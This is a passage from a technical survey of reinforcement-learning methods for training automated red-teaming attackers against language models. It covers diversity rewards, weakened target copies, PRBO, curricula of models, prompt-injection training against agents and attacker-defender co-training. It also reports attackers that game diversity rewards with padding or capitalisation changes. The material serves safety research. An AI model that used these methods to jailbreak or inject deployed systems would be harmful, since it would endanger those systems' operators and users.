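All of these rewards depend on a measure of difference, and an attacker can score well on it with attacks that differ in unhelpful ways. For example, the goal might be to get a shop's chatbot to reveal a secret discount code. One attacker asks for the code in three stories, set in a police station, on a spaceship and at a school. Another uses a story, a false claim to be the manager and a word game. A third uses a story every time but drifts from the goal, asking for the code, then a rude joke, then an opinion on politics.

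Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoFiBreak*, measured how similar attacks are on average when they share a goal, a strategy or both. Applying their averages to the example gives these distances:

| Attacker | Strategies | Goals | Average embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retells one story | One | One | 0.28 |
| Changes strategy | Three | One | 0.35 |
| Loses the goal | One | Three | 0.65 |

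The second attacker is the most useful because it tests three possible weaknesses. But changing strategy adds only 0.07 to the distance, while changing the goal adds 0.37. An attacker trained with this diversity reward and no check on its goal would learn to change the goal. With a check, its main incentive would be the 0.07 for changing strategy, which it could easily match by changing the setting and vocabulary. Measuring diversity by wording would work no better, since the three stories might share hardly any word sequences.

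According to He et al., RL-Hammer earned its rewards for differences in wording and meaning by changing capital letters or putting irrelevant text at the front, without changing its underlying strategy. Beutel et al. found that their attacker earned diversity rewards by padding its attacks with arbitrary text, and added the length penalty to prevent this.

### Goals first, then attacks

Beutel and colleagues, at OpenAI, combined conditioning with a diversity term. They first had a language model produce thousands of goals, either from a few examples or by rewriting old attacks from a public dataset. The old attacks rarely work on a modern model, but they cover many subjects. For each goal, the model also wrote the criterion that became the yes-or-no question for judging success.

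The attacker, a model about the size of GPT-3.5 without safety training, then received a goal and a simple example attack. Part of its reward depended on how closely its first attack resembled the example. Because each goal had a different example, this reward made attacks for different goals less alike.

Next, the attacker made further attempts at the same goal. It could see its earlier attacks and whether they had worked, and its instructions asked for a new one. The diversity term rewarded distance from the most similar earlier attempt:

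$$R_{\text{div}}(y_T)=1-\max_{t<T}\cos\big(\phi_s(y_t),\phi_s(y_T)\big)$$

Using the maximum means that a near copy of any one earlier attempt earns little, however different it is from the rest. The subscript $s$ stands for style. To focus on style, the researchers worked out which directions in the embeddings represent the goals and removed them. Suppose two attacks have the embeddings (0.90, 0.44, 0) and (0.90, 0, 0.44), where the first number represents their shared goal. The distance between them is about 0.19. Without the first number, the embeddings have nothing in common and the distance rises to 1, so the change of style dominates the reward.

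The table shows results for jailbreaks of GPT-4 Turbo, averaged over ten attempts per goal. A moderation classifier checked whether each reply was unsafe, and a question specific to each goal was used to check whether the attack had achieved it.

| Attacker | Unsafe reply (%) | Stated goal achieved (%) | Overall distance | Style distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 96 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
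| Curiosity | 69 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Goals and examples | 89 | 15 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Also rewarded for differing from earlier attempts | 86 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| The same, with goals removed from the embeddings | 79 | 3 | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Each addition made the attacks more varied in style, with only a modest drop in the unsafe replies they drew. But most attacks did not follow the goal the attacker was given. The best attacker achieved the stated goal only 15% of the time, and rewarding differences from earlier attempts cut this to 3%.

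The reward is a likely explanation. Beutel and colleagues multiplied its main components, but calculated the success component as the average of the moderation score and the goal's score. An attack could therefore ignore the goal and still get half the success reward. The reward for resembling the example kept the attacker on the example's subject, but it applied only to the first attempt. In later attempts, the attacker could make its attacks different by drifting away from that subject.

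For prompt injections, the question attached to each goal was the only test of success, so an attack that ignored its goal earned no reward. The trained attackers achieved their goals 32% to 42% of the time, compared with 2% for the same model without this training. The overall distance between their attacks was 0.20 or 0.21, nearly as high as that model's 0.23. The attacker trained without a reward for differing from earlier attempts was just as varied on this measure, so most of the variety came from the goals.

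The ablations support this, though each version was run only once. In the jailbreak task, the goal-specific question alone did little to increase diversity, while the reward for resembling the examples increased it considerably. During testing, every attacker saw its earlier attempts and was asked for something different, but only attackers trained with the diversity term became more varied over successive attempts.

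### Rewarding variety only among successes

Song and colleagues built on this work with two diversity rewards. One uses a language model to label the strategies in each conversation and favors strategies that are rare in the group. The other rewards distance between attacks' embeddings after the goal is removed from them. An attack earns either reward only if its own success score passes a threshold. In DiveR-CT, the minimum applies to the average score, so a failed attack can still earn a diversity reward.

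The researchers tested versions of this reward on 30 HarmBench goals, with five attacks on each. They measured diversity as the average distance between attacks on the same goal.

| Version | ASR@1 (%) | ASR@5 (%) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 66.7 | 93.3 | 0.259 |
| No strategy reward | 57.3 | 90.0 | 0.235 |
| No distance reward | 60.0 | 93.3 | 0.177 |
| Goal left in the embeddings | 70.7 | 100.0 | 0.220 |
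| Success threshold set to zero | 41.3 | 86.7 | 0.321 |

With the threshold at zero, the attacker scored highest on diversity and lowest on success, so a developer who looked only at diversity would pick the least successful version. The 25-point drop in ASR@1 is too large to be chance. The other differences in ASR@1 are ten points or less, and 150 attacks per version are too few to reliably distinguish them from noise.

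Comparing CoFiBreak with SEMA also provides a fairly clean test of adding a diversity term. The two share a base model, warm-up, training target and success reward, but only CoFiBreak has a diversity term. On HarmBench, both had an ASR@10 of 98.1% against their training target, while CoFiBreak's diversity score was 0.363 and SEMA's was 0.197.

That score resembles what CoFiBreak was rewarded for, so Song and colleagues also counted strategies from a separate list of 397. CoFiBreak used 1.6 to 2.0 times as many strategies as SEMA across equal numbers of successful attacks on GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The most successful strategies differed between the three target models, so an attacker that uses few strategies could make one of them look safer than it is.

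### One attacker for many goals

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, from researchers at NVIDIA, relies mainly on conditioning. A large language model expands each goal into more specific versions and suggests approaches, and the attacker receives a different combination each time. The large model also writes a checklist for each goal, which a judge uses to score the target's replies. The aim is to train an attacker that can pursue goals it has never seen, including ones that ordinary safety classifiers don't cover, such as leaking data.

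Training raised the success rate of the attacker, Qwen3-8B, from 33.89% to 85% on the kinds of goal used in training, and from 20.87% to 29.35% on new goals. The two gains aren't directly comparable, because the judge used the same checklists that had supplied the reward for familiar goals, while the researchers used separate detection programs from garak, an open-source tool for testing language models, for new goals. Even so, much of the improvement probably didn't carry over to new goals. A different version of the attacker reached 37.8% on new goals, although this version did best on familiar ones.

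Successful attacks from the untrained model were slightly more diverse than those from the best trained attackers. Among the trained attackers, however, the more successful ones tended to produce more diverse attacks, the opposite of the usual trade-off. The varied inputs may be the reason, since the researchers found that the attackers often used the suggestions they had been given.

The diversity term they then added helped one configuration and ruined another. It is unusual because it rewards distance from a fixed set of attacks written by the untrained model and never compares the new attacks with one another. An attacker could earn the full reward by finding one attack unlike any in the set and repeating it. He and colleagues designed PIPETTE to avoid this problem by regularly updating the list of known strategies. They also keep the old entries so that the attacker can't gain by returning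 to a strategy it has dropped.

The size of the rewards may have contributed to the collapse. The NVIDIA researchers gave the two terms equal weight. Their appendix on diversity lists a reward of 0.2 for a successful attack, although other parts of the paper give 1.0 for the best configuration. If the reward was 0.2 and failed attacks could earn the diversity reward, a failed attack would earn more than a successful one whenever it was more than 0.2 further from the fixed set. But the configuration that improved also used 0.2, so the reward size can't be the whole explanation.

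### A phase or a constant term

None of these studies separates the effect of an exploration phase from that of a constant diversity term. Separating them would require comparing four attackers with the same total amount of training: one with only the phase, one with only the term, one with both and one with neither. Jailbreak-R1 has both, and its ablation removed only the phase. CoFiBreak and SEMA differ in the diversity term, and neither has an exploration phase. No study tests an attacker that explores first and then trains on success alone, which would show whether early variety lasts.

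PIPETTE reverses Jailbreak-R1's order by training the attacker to succeed first and diversify later. The attacker gets no reward for new strategies until it has collected enough successes to build the first list. He and colleagues didn't test other orders, but their results suggest that variety doesn't have to come first when the attacker can already succeed.

Comparing finished attackers from different papers doesn't settle the question. In Song and colleagues' tests, Jailbreak-R1 was only slightly more diverse than SEMA on AdvBench (0.193 vs. 0.174) but far more diverse on HarmBench (0.320 vs. 0.197). The two models also differ in their base models, their training targets and whether they send one message or several.

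A separate exploration phase and a diversity term in the reward may also serve different purposes. Under the reward formula that Guo and colleagues give for Jailbreak-R1's final stage, a failed attack earns nothing, however unusual it is. Only the exploration phase rewards variety among failures, so it should help most when every early attack fails. Guo and colleagues tested the phase by removing it from a pipeline that already had example attacks and weakened targets to supply early successes, which is where the phase is least needed.

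## Graded rewards and targets of rising difficulty

When the attacker gets no reward at the start of training, another way to give it some early success is to reward partial progress or start with an easier target. The table lists four sources of this early signal. In it, a "weakened copy" is a version of the target that refuses less.

| Source of early signal | What earns reward early on | What the trainer needs |
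|---|---|---|
| Partial scores from a judge | Replies that meet some of the judge's criteria | The target's replies |
| A weakened copy in the reward | Attacks that work on the copy, even if the original blocks them | The target's replies and one copy |
| A sequence of weakened copies | Attacks that work on the current copy | Several copies |
| A sequence of different models | Attacks that work on the current model | Access to several models |

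### Partial scores from a judge

Partial scores require no change to the target. The judge checks each reply against several criteria, and the attacker earns part of the reward for each one met. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński, Rossi et al., 2026) used scores from 0 to 100 for goals involving weapons materials, explosives and illegal drugs. A reply scores zero unless it passes three tests of relevance and accuracy. It then earns a sixth of the total for each of six criteria it meets, and only a score of 100 counts as a success.

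A graded score separates a vague answer from a complete one, which helps an attacker that already gets partial answers. Every refusal still gets zero, so the score does little for an attacker that gets only refusals. Burzyński and colleagues ran 12 experiments, each with one goal and one target. In 11 of them, attackers trained directly against the original target with these scores ended with no successes.

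A judge can also reward the attack itself. In Nellessen and Kachman's study, the judge scored how coherent the attacker's strategy was. The attacker can earn this reward from its first attempt, but coherent plans that never work can earn it too.

### Adding a weakened copy to the reward

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-RT*, took early signal from a weakened copy of the target. Their attacker has two parts. One model writes a general strategy, and another applies the strategy to a particular harmful request. Only the strategy writer learns during training. Each attack goes to both the copy and the original, and the reward depends on which of them it gets past:

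$$R_s=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the copy blocks the attack}\\ 1 & \text{if the attack works on the copy only}\\ 2 & \text{if the attack works on both}\end{cases}$$

An attack that works on the original but not on the copy earns nothing, but Liu and colleagues found that this was uncommon.

As with Jailbreak-R1's weakened targets, the copy lets the attacker start learning long before it beats the original. But rewarding success on the copy can also favor the wrong strategy. A strategy that always works on the copy and never on the original earns an average reward of 1, while one that works on both models 40% of the time earns only 0.8, even though only the second is useful. An extra reward is guaranteed not to change which behavior is best only if it takes a particular mathematical form. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that theirs doesn't, which makes the choice of copy crucial.

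Ideally, the copy would have all the original's weaknesses and some others. To find a suitable one, the researchers made a series of copies, each refusing less than the last, and tried the same attacks on all of them. An attack that works on one copy should also work on every copy that refuses less. If 1 marks a success, results of 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 from the original to the weakest copy fit this pattern, but 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 don't, because the attack works on one copy and fails on the next. The earlier of those two copies is the "first inverse" for that attack.

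A copy's first inverse rate is the share of attacks for which it is the first inverse. Liu and colleagues use the last copy before this rate rises sharply. In tests on six targets, that copy produced the most successful attacker, and copies that refused even less did not improve the attacker further. The researchers think those copies had lost some of their general ability to write sensible replies, so their weaknesses no longer matched the original's.

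### Stopping poor attempts early

Auto-RT also ends unpromising attempts before they reach the target. It checks whether the strategy differs enough from earlier ones, and whether the attack still asks for what the original request asked for. If either check fails, the attempt ends with a penalty, $c$:

$$R=\begin{cases}R_s & \text{if the attack passes both checks}\\ -c & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

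This avoids testing attacks that are repetitive or off topic. It also addresses a problem with mixed rewards, which an attacker can raise by becoming more varied even when the target blocks everything. Training then drifts away from finding attacks that work. Under Auto-RT's rule, passing the checks only avoids a penalty, and an attack must get past one of the two models to earn a positive reward. Under CoFiBreak's opposite rule, an attack must succeed before it can earn anything for diversity.

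In the version of *Auto-RT* presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call this step "dynamic strategy pruning".

### What the weakened copy added

Liu and colleagues used half of HarmBench's 200 standard requests for training and half for testing, with 16 open models as targets. The average success rate was 21.75% with plain reinforcement learning and 38.38% with Auto-RT. The conference abstract calls this 16.63-point difference a maximum, but it is the average in the results of the paper's first version. The gain was 42 points on Gemma 2 2B and zero on Gemma 2 9B, where plain reinforcement learning already succeeded 44.85% of the time.

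For ten of the targets, the paper also gives results with only one of the two techniques. These are the averages:

| Version | Success rate (%) | Similarity of strategies | Success rate after the target was defended (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 18.1 | 0.57 | 14.4 |
| With early stopping only | 20.7 | 0.52 | 35.9 |
| With the weakened copy only | 26.0 | 0.60 | 35.6 |
| With both | 36.0 | 0.50 | 35.9 |

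Together, the two techniques added more than the sum of their separate gains. Early stopping alone added 2.6 points and the copy alone added 7.9, but the combination added 17.9.

Liu and colleagues say that both techniques made the strategies more diverse, but the copy alone made them more similar on seven of the ten targets. This fits earlier evidence that rewarding success narrows an attacker's range of strategies. The diversity check in the early-stopping rule seems to have counteracted that effect.

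The last column comes from a second round of attacks, after the researchers had defended each target against the strategies from the first round. It should show whether an attacker can keep finding new weaknesses. But with early stopping alone, the average success rate rose sharply after the defense, from 7% to 48% on Gemma 2 2B. A defense shouldn't make a model that much easier to attack, so these figures are hard to interpret as a measure of coverage.

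The success rates also cover only each attacker's best 100 strategies, and the paper defines the ranking using the test requests themselves. Choosing the best of up to 9,000 strategies this way inflates the scores, especially if the strategies vary a lot in quality. Auto-RT's strategies varied more than those from plain reinforcement learning, so part of its lead may come from the selection.

### Correcting for likelihood

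Auto-RT gives an attack one point for working on the copy, no matter how far it is from working on the original. Chowdhury and colleagues at Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, introduced the propensity bound (PRBO) in 2025 to measure that distance. Transluce's summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page describes it as a lower bound on how often and how much a model's replies meet criteria written in ordinary language.

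For each attack $x$, the weakened copy writes a reply $y$. In the form that Burzyński and colleagues used, the reward is:

$$R_{\text{PRBO}}(x,y)=\lambda\,S(x,y)+\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}$$

$S$ is the judge's score for the reply, shifted so that 0 is perfect and −100 is worthless, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of $S$. The reply has probability $p$ under the original target and $q$ under the copy. The reward is lower when the copy writes a reply that the original would be much less likely to write.

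Suppose the copy's reply to an attack is perfect and has a log-probability of −200 under the copy and −260 under the original, so the reward is −60. Another attack gets an equally good reply with log-probabilities of −200 and −230, so its reward is −30. The original would almost certainly refuse both attacks, and a judge reading those refusals would score them the same. The second attack still earns a higher reward under PRBO because it brings the original closer to giving the harmful reply.

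The term "bound" comes from the following inequality:

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[e^{\lambda S}\big]=\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\Big[\tfrac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\,e^{\lambda S}\Big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\Big[\lambda S+\log\tfrac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\Big]$$

The left side is the log of an average over the original's own replies. Each reply contributes 1 to the average if it is perfect and almost nothing if it is a refusal, so unless perfect replies are extremely rare, the left side is close to the log of their probability. The right side, the average PRBO reward, can't exceed the left side because the log of an average is never less than the average of the logs. Raising the reward therefore raises a guaranteed minimum for the left side. But the left side can be far above that minimum, for example if the original would give a harmful reply in a different style from the copy's.

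A later version also samples a reply from the original. For that reply the two probabilities are the same, so the reward is just $\lambda S$. The attacker receives the larger of the two rewards, minus log 2 to account for the choice. The copy's replies provide the signal while successes are rare, and the original's replies provide it once attacks begin to work.

PRBO was very sensitive to its settings in Burzyński and colleagues' experiments. They tried 17 combinations of reward version and $\lambda$ on a single goal, and only two produced any successes. With the best version, a $\lambda$ of 1.1 gave a success rate of 19.9%, while 0.9 gave 0% and 1.3 gave 0.8%. The method also needs the probability of a given reply under the original target, so the text of the replies isn't enough.

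### From weakened copies to the original

The attacker trains against a sequence of weakened copies of the target, one at a time, and then against the original. Once the attacker learns to beat a copy, the trainer replaces it with one that refuses more, so the attacker can't keep earning reward from the easier copy. Jailbreak-R1 used three copies, but Guo and colleagues didn't report how much the copies improved success against the original.

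Burzyński and colleagues tested this directly with a method they call Curriculum of Models. It uses six versions of the target, numbered from 5, which rarely refuses, down to 0, the original. At each training step, the attacker writes 64 attacks on one goal, and GRPO updates it using the judge's scores, $s_i$. The rule for advancing from version $k$ is:

$$k\leftarrow k-1\quad\text{if}\quad \frac{1}{64}\sum_{i=1}^{64}s_i\ \ge\ 60$$

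In a typical successful run, the average score drops after each change of target and then recovers. The rule for advancing uses partial scores, so the attacker can move to the next target without a single complete success. For example, a group in which every reply meets four of the six criteria averages 66.

The attacker was Qwen3.5-9B, and the targets were Gemma 4 31B, with and without reasoning, and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The researchers trained a separate attacker for each of four goals per target, with three runs each. Curriculum of Models had a higher average success rate than direct training and PRBO in all 12 settings. The table gives averages over the four goals, in percent:

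| Target | Direct training | PRBO | Curriculum of Models | Lowest and highest goal for Curriculum of Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B without reasoning | 0 | 2 | 16 | 0.4 to 50 |
| Gemma 4 31B with reasoning | 0 | 0 | 13 | 0.3 to 34 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4 | 0 | 45 | 26 to 61 |

The advantage was sometimes tiny. On three goals against Gemma, the success rate was below 1%, and some runs had no successes. The main obstacle on these goals was the strict definition of success. Between 47% and 80% of attacks still drew replies that met at least four of the six criteria, so the attackers had learned to get past most refusals.

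PRBO had a more severe form of this problem on one of the three goals, where the attacker learned to get only partial answers. On that goal, 96% of its attacks drew a reply that met at least one of the six criteria, but only 27% drew one that met at least four, and none drew one that met all six.

### Goals chosen to be hard

The 12 settings favored a curriculum by design. For each target, Burzyński and colleagues chose goals on which an attacker without reinforcement learning had failed in thousands of attempts, but which a weakened copy of the target would readily answer. This is a reasonable way to study training that starts without any reward, but the results don't show how much a curriculum helps with ordinary goals.

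In a separate experiment, the researchers tested gpt-oss-120b on the four goals they had picked as hard for Gemma. Only the curriculum worked on all four. Direct training did slightly better on three of them, with success rates of 86% to 91% compared with the curriculum's 81% to 88%, but it scored zero in every run on the fourth, where the curriculum reached 71%.

The comparison with PRBO also depends partly on whether the attacker refused to write attacks, which Qwen3.5-9B often does. For direct training, the researchers first reduced these refusals with light supervised fine-tuning, but PRBO and Curriculum of Models started from the unmodified attacker. In 40 of 48 single-goal PRBO runs, the attacker never stopped refusing, and all 40 runs scored zero.

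PRBO's reward may have made this harder to correct. When an attacker refuses to write an attack, PRBO sets the judge's score to −100 but keeps the log-probability terms, which differ from one attempt to the next. If every attempt in a group is a refusal, GRPO will still treat some as better than others, for reasons unrelated to attacking the target. Under Curriculum of Models, all refusals score zero, so a group of refusals produces no misleading signal. The attacker's first real attacks then earn high scores because the weakest copy rarely refuses.

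The attacker's refusals only partly explained PRBO's poor results. On one of the explosives goals, the researchers gave PRBO an attacker that had already stopped refusing, but only one of three runs had any successes, with a success rate of 7.8%. Curriculum of Models averaged 61% on the same goal. Increasing the group size from 64 to 256 didn't help either, though those runs had fewer training steps.

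### Steps that are too large

Burzyński and colleagues varied the curriculum on a single weapons goal, with three runs for each setting. With three versions of the target instead of six, every run reached the original target and then failed against it, so the gap in difficulty between neighboring targets has to be small enough for the attacker to cross. Narrowing the gap further by using 11 versions worked about as well as using six.

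Advancing too soon also caused failures. When the required average score was 20 instead of 60, one of three runs got stuck before it reached the original. Thresholds from 40 to 90 gave similar final scores, but at 90 the attacker took almost twice as long to reach the original as at 60.

With a KL penalty weight of 2, two of three runs failed before reaching the original, probably because the attacker couldn't move far enough from its starting point. Weights from 0 to 1 gave similar success scores. Without any penalty, though, the output of two of the three attackers lost almost all its randomness, which the scores didn't reflect.

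### Easy goals as preparation for hard ones

Training on a mix of easy and hard goals may work as a curriculum. Chowdhury and colleagues suggested that an attacker trained on many related goals can learn from the easy ones first, then apply what it has learned to the hard ones. Nobody has to order the goals by difficulty, because under GRPO the attacker learns only from groups of attempts with mixed results. Easy goals produce most of those groups at first, and harder goals produce more as the attacker improves.

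For example, suppose an attacker succeeds 5% of the time on an easy goal and 0.1% of the time on a hard one. By the formula for informative groups, a group of 64 attacks has a 96% chance of containing both successes and failures on the easy goal and a 6% chance on the hard one. If training on the easy goal raises the success rate on the hard goal to 1%, the chance of a mixed group on the hard goal rises to 47%.

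Burzyński and colleagues trained attackers on eight goals at once and tested them on 39 others. Under Curriculum of Models, each training goal had its own place in the sequence of copies, so the attacker could face the original target on one goal while still working against a weakened copy on another. The table gives success rates on the 39 new goals, in percent:

| Target | Direct training | PRBO | Curriculum of Models |
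|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B without reasoning | 7.0 | 60.0 | 44.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 56.4 | 62.8 | 54.3 |

PRBO did best on both targets, after failing almost completely with single goals. All its attackers stopped refusing during this training. The easier goals may have helped them get started, as the hypothesis predicts. The training also used 256 attacks per update instead of 64, which may have helped too, though larger groups alone hadn't made PRBO succeed with a single goal.

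Direct training did slightly better than Curriculum of Models on gpt-oss-120b, so a sequence of copies added nothing there. On Gemma, two of the three direct runs had almost no success and nearly all of the 7.0% came from the third, so a mix of goals doesn't guarantee that training will start.

These results fit the hypothesis but don't test it. The researchers chose the eight training goals at random but selected the single goals for difficulty. Direct training had already succeeded on three of four less carefully selected goals for gpt-oss-120b, without any other goals to learn from. A better test would train one attacker on hard goals alone and another on the same hard goals mixed with easy ones.

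### A sequence of different models

Making weakened copies usually requires access to the target's weights. Yin and colleagues avoided this by training an attacker against a series of existing models, which they could query but not modify. The final targets were two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Luna and the more robust GPT-5.6-Terra. They tested prompt injections in AgentDyn, a sandboxed benchmark with 560 cases in which an AI agent works with code repositories, shopping sites or everyday tasks.

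Their baselines were two existing methods for learning from rare successes. PISmith, which Yin and colleagues also used within each stage of their own method, multiplies the advantage of successful attacks by:

$$\gamma(\bar r)=1+(\gamma_{\max}-1)\,\max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{r_0-\bar r}{r_0}\Big)$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group, $r_0$ is the level below which successes count as scarce, and $\gamma_{\max}$ is the largest multiplier. Suppose $r_0$ is 0.5 and $\gamma_{\max}$ is 5. If one of 16 attacks succeeds, the multiplier is 4.5, and the advantage of that attack rises from 3.9 to 17.4. If none succeeds, all the advantages are zero and the multiplier has no effect.

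PISmith also replaces the KL penalty with its bonus for randomness, which stops once the attacker's output is random enough. Against GPT-5-nano on another benchmark, PISmith succeeded in 95% of single attempts, compared with 86% for RL-Hammer and 11% for ordinary GRPO.

RL-Hammer trains the attacker against a weak model and the final target at the same time. Like Auto-RT, it can reward attacks that work only on an easier model. But Auto-RT's easier model is a copy chosen to share the target's weaknesses, while Yin and colleagues used an unrelated model, Llama-3.1-8B, as the weak model in RL-Hammer. If the final target blocks everything, the attacker gets reward only from the weak model and learns whatever works on it.

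The table shows how the attackers did against the two final targets:

| Targets during training | ASR@10 on GPT-5.6-Luna (%) | ASR@10 on GPT-5.6-Terra (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Final target only (PISmith) | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Final target and Llama-3.1-8B together (RL-Hammer) | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, then Luna | 1.4 | not reported |
| GPT-5-nano, then Luna | 87.5 | not reported |
| GPT-5-nano, then Terra | not reported | 1.6 |
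| GPT-5-nano, then Luna, then Terra | 93.8 | 45.0 |

Changing the first target from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5-nano raised the attacker's success rate against Luna from 1.4% to 87.5%. GPT-4o-mini was an easy target, and the attacker trained on it became good at attacking that model. But its attacks openly contradicted the user's request, a kind of attack that robust models learn to reject. Training against GPT-5-nano produced attacks that fit in with the request, and later stages refined that approach.

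Skipping the middle stage had just as large an effect, lowering the attacker's success rate against Terra from 45.0% to 1.6%. Adding Terra as a last stage also improved the attacker's results on Luna, the earlier target.

The 45.0% includes the code-repository cases that the attacker trained on. On the two kinds of task it hadn't trained on, its ASR@10 was 38.7% against Terra and 92.6% against Luna. It also succeeded in 29.9% of cases against Terra on AgentDojo, a different benchmark.

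### Some success at the start of every stage

Yin and colleagues draw a general rule from these results: each stage must begin with some success against its target. In terms of informative groups, the requirement for stage $\ell$ is:

$$\Lambda_K\big(\pi_{\ell-1},M_\ell\big)\ \ge\ \tau$$

The attacker from the previous stage is $\pi_{\ell-1}$, the next target is $M_\ell$, and $\Lambda_K$ is the expected share of groups of $K$ attacks that contain both successes and failures. The threshold $\tau$ must be above zero. Ordering targets from weak to strong doesn't ensure a mix of successes and failures, because the next target may still block every attack.

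The researchers stop updating the attacker and test it against the next target on the training tasks. If it never succeeds, they look for an easier target. They pick the most robust model against which the attacker has at least some success, going straight to the final target when possible. This test takes far fewer resources than running a whole stage and finding that the attacker learned nothing.

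Training can work even when the attacker rarely succeeds at first. After training on GPT-5-nano, the attacker failed in all 1,800 attempts against Terra. After a further stage on Luna, it succeeded against Terra in 1.9% of attempts, or about 34 times. These successes all came from 11 of the 180 training tasks (6.1%), on which it succeeded about 30% of the time. Further training raised its ASR@10 on the same 180 tasks to 58.3%.

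The example also shows why an average success rate isn't enough to judge whether a stage can begin. If the 1.9% success rate had been spread evenly over all 180 tasks, about a quarter of groups of 16 would have been informative. With the successes concentrated on 11 tasks, only about 6% of groups are, but those tasks provide a signal every time they come up.

The rule sets no minimum success rate. Under the researchers' practical test, one success in 1,800 attempts would allow a stage to begin, but that might be too little to learn from. A test with no successes also doesn't prove that a stage can't work. The attacker that skipped Luna ended with a few successes against Terra, so it must eventually have received some signal in training.

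The results of Burzyński and colleagues support a similar rule for weakened copies, since their runs failed when the copies were too far apart or the attacker moved on too early. However, they decide when to advance by how well the attacker has mastered the current target, while Yin and colleagues test the attacker on the next one. The GPT-4o-mini experiment shows that high scores on the current target don't guarantee any success on the next. Testing on the next target requires extra queries, which may be unnecessary when neighboring copies are very similar.

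A finished attacker can also be trained further against a new target. Without further training, the Terra attacker had an ASR@10 between 21.8% and 95.4% on six models it had never trained against, including 47.3% on the newer GPT-6-Luna. Another stage of training on one of the six, Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2, raised its ASR@10 on that model from 35.5% to 82.3%. The same stage also raised its ASR@10 on the next version, Muse-Spark-1.3, from 22.0% to 73.9%. The Terra attacker had an ASR@10 of 7.3% on GPT-5.6-Sol, the most robust model in its family, which should be enough for another stage of training, but Yin and colleagues couldn't afford to run it.

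### Training budgets and diversity

Burzyński and colleagues matched training budgets fairly closely. In the single-goal experiments, every method had 400 steps of 64 attacks, or 25,600 in total. Curriculum of Models spent some of these on weakened copies of the target, so it made fewer attempts against the original than direct training did. Direct training had the extra supervised fine-tuning, and PRBO needed replies from both the copy and the original. Neither difference would explain the curriculum's lead. However, the totals leave out the work of making the copies, which direct training doesn't need.

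Yin and colleagues don't report the number of steps or queries in each stage. Their staged attackers had two or three stages and the direct baselines had one, so some of the difference could come from extra training. Extra training can't explain the effect of the first target, because both attackers in that comparison had two stages. It could explain part of the effect of the middle stage, since the attacker that scored 45.0% had one more stage than the one that scored 1.6%. Giving the shorter sequence the same number of queries to Terra and Luna combined would show whether it does.

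Neither study reports a diversity score, so their results show that training against a sequence of targets can make an attacker succeed, but not that it helps the attacker find a wider range of weaknesses. There are some signs that the range of attacks narrows. Burzyński and colleagues read the successful attacks and found that separately trained attackers had arrived at similar strategies, often giving the target an expert role. Yin and colleagues used PISmith in every stage, and a study by He and colleagues had found that PISmith's attacks stopped adding new strategies early in training.

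Changing the target could also increase variety, because the attacker must try something else if its old attacks fail on the new model. In both studies, the style of attack changed as the targets became harder. But if each new style replaces the old one, the finished attacker could be as repetitive as one trained on a single target. Saving attacks from every stage, as Lee and colleagues did with their GFlowNet, would preserve the earlier styles.

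## Defenders that learn alongside the attacker

In a target curriculum, the trainer decides when the attacker moves on to a harder model. In co-training, the target is a defender that learns to resist the attacks that work, so the attacker has to find others. The task gets harder as the attacker improves, without anyone planning the steps.

A defender that trains alongside the attacker hardens against the specific attacks that attacker relies on, whereas a scheduled target may not resist them. Co-training also produces a more robust model, which is often the developer's original goal.

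The drawback of training the defender alongside the attacker is less control over the pace. A trainer who schedules the targets can replace one that proves too hard, as Yin and colleagues did. A defender in training can become too strong from one update to the next, and the trainer can go back to an easier version only if they have kept earlier copies.

### How the contest can break down

One side can win outright. If an update to the defender leaves the attacker with almost no successes, the attacker is back to having almost no reward to learn from. The defender also has little left to learn, because it already resists nearly everything the attacker tries.

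The two sides can also get stuck in a cycle. For example, if an attacker has two tricks and the defender forgets how to resist one as it learns to resist the other, the attacker can keep switching between them. The attack success rate then rises and falls as though both sides were improving, even though the attacker still has only two tricks after ten rounds.

### A head start for the attacker

AdvGRPO, the method in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, trains the attacker alone before alternating between attacker and defender every ten steps. This head start is meant to keep the defender from winning early. When both models started untrained, the defender dominated, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering strong ones. Half of the defender's requests are harmless, and it earns reward for answering them helpfully, so it can't win by refusing everything.

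The attacker's reward has separate channels. One scores the target's reply, another scores the attack itself for staying on goal and following its instructions, and reasoning models get a third for their written thinking. If the trainer simply added these scores, the channel with the widest spread would decide almost everything. AdvGRPO normalizes each channel within its group first:

$$z_{c,i}=\frac{r_{c,i}-\mu_c}{\sigma_c},\qquad A_i=\operatorname{norm}\Big(\sum_c w_c\,z_{c,i}\Big)$$

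Here $r_{c,i}$ is the score of attack $i$ on channel $c$, $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are that channel's mean and standard deviation in the group, and $w_c$ is its weight. The last step rescales the sums across the whole batch. The table shows a made-up batch of four attacks, with the method's weights of 1 for the reply and 0.5 for the attack.

| Attack | Reply score | Attack score | Advantage if scores are added first | Advantage if channels are normalized first |
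|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.06 | 1.34 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.45 |
| C | 0 | 0.6 | −0.94 | −0.45 |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | −1.06 | −1.34 |

A and B work equally well, but A is better written. Normalizing first widens the gap between them from 0.12 to 0.89. It also lets the second channel provide a signal when every attack in a group fails. But if 0.6 and 0.5 differ only because the judge is inconsistent, normalizing widens that gap just as much.

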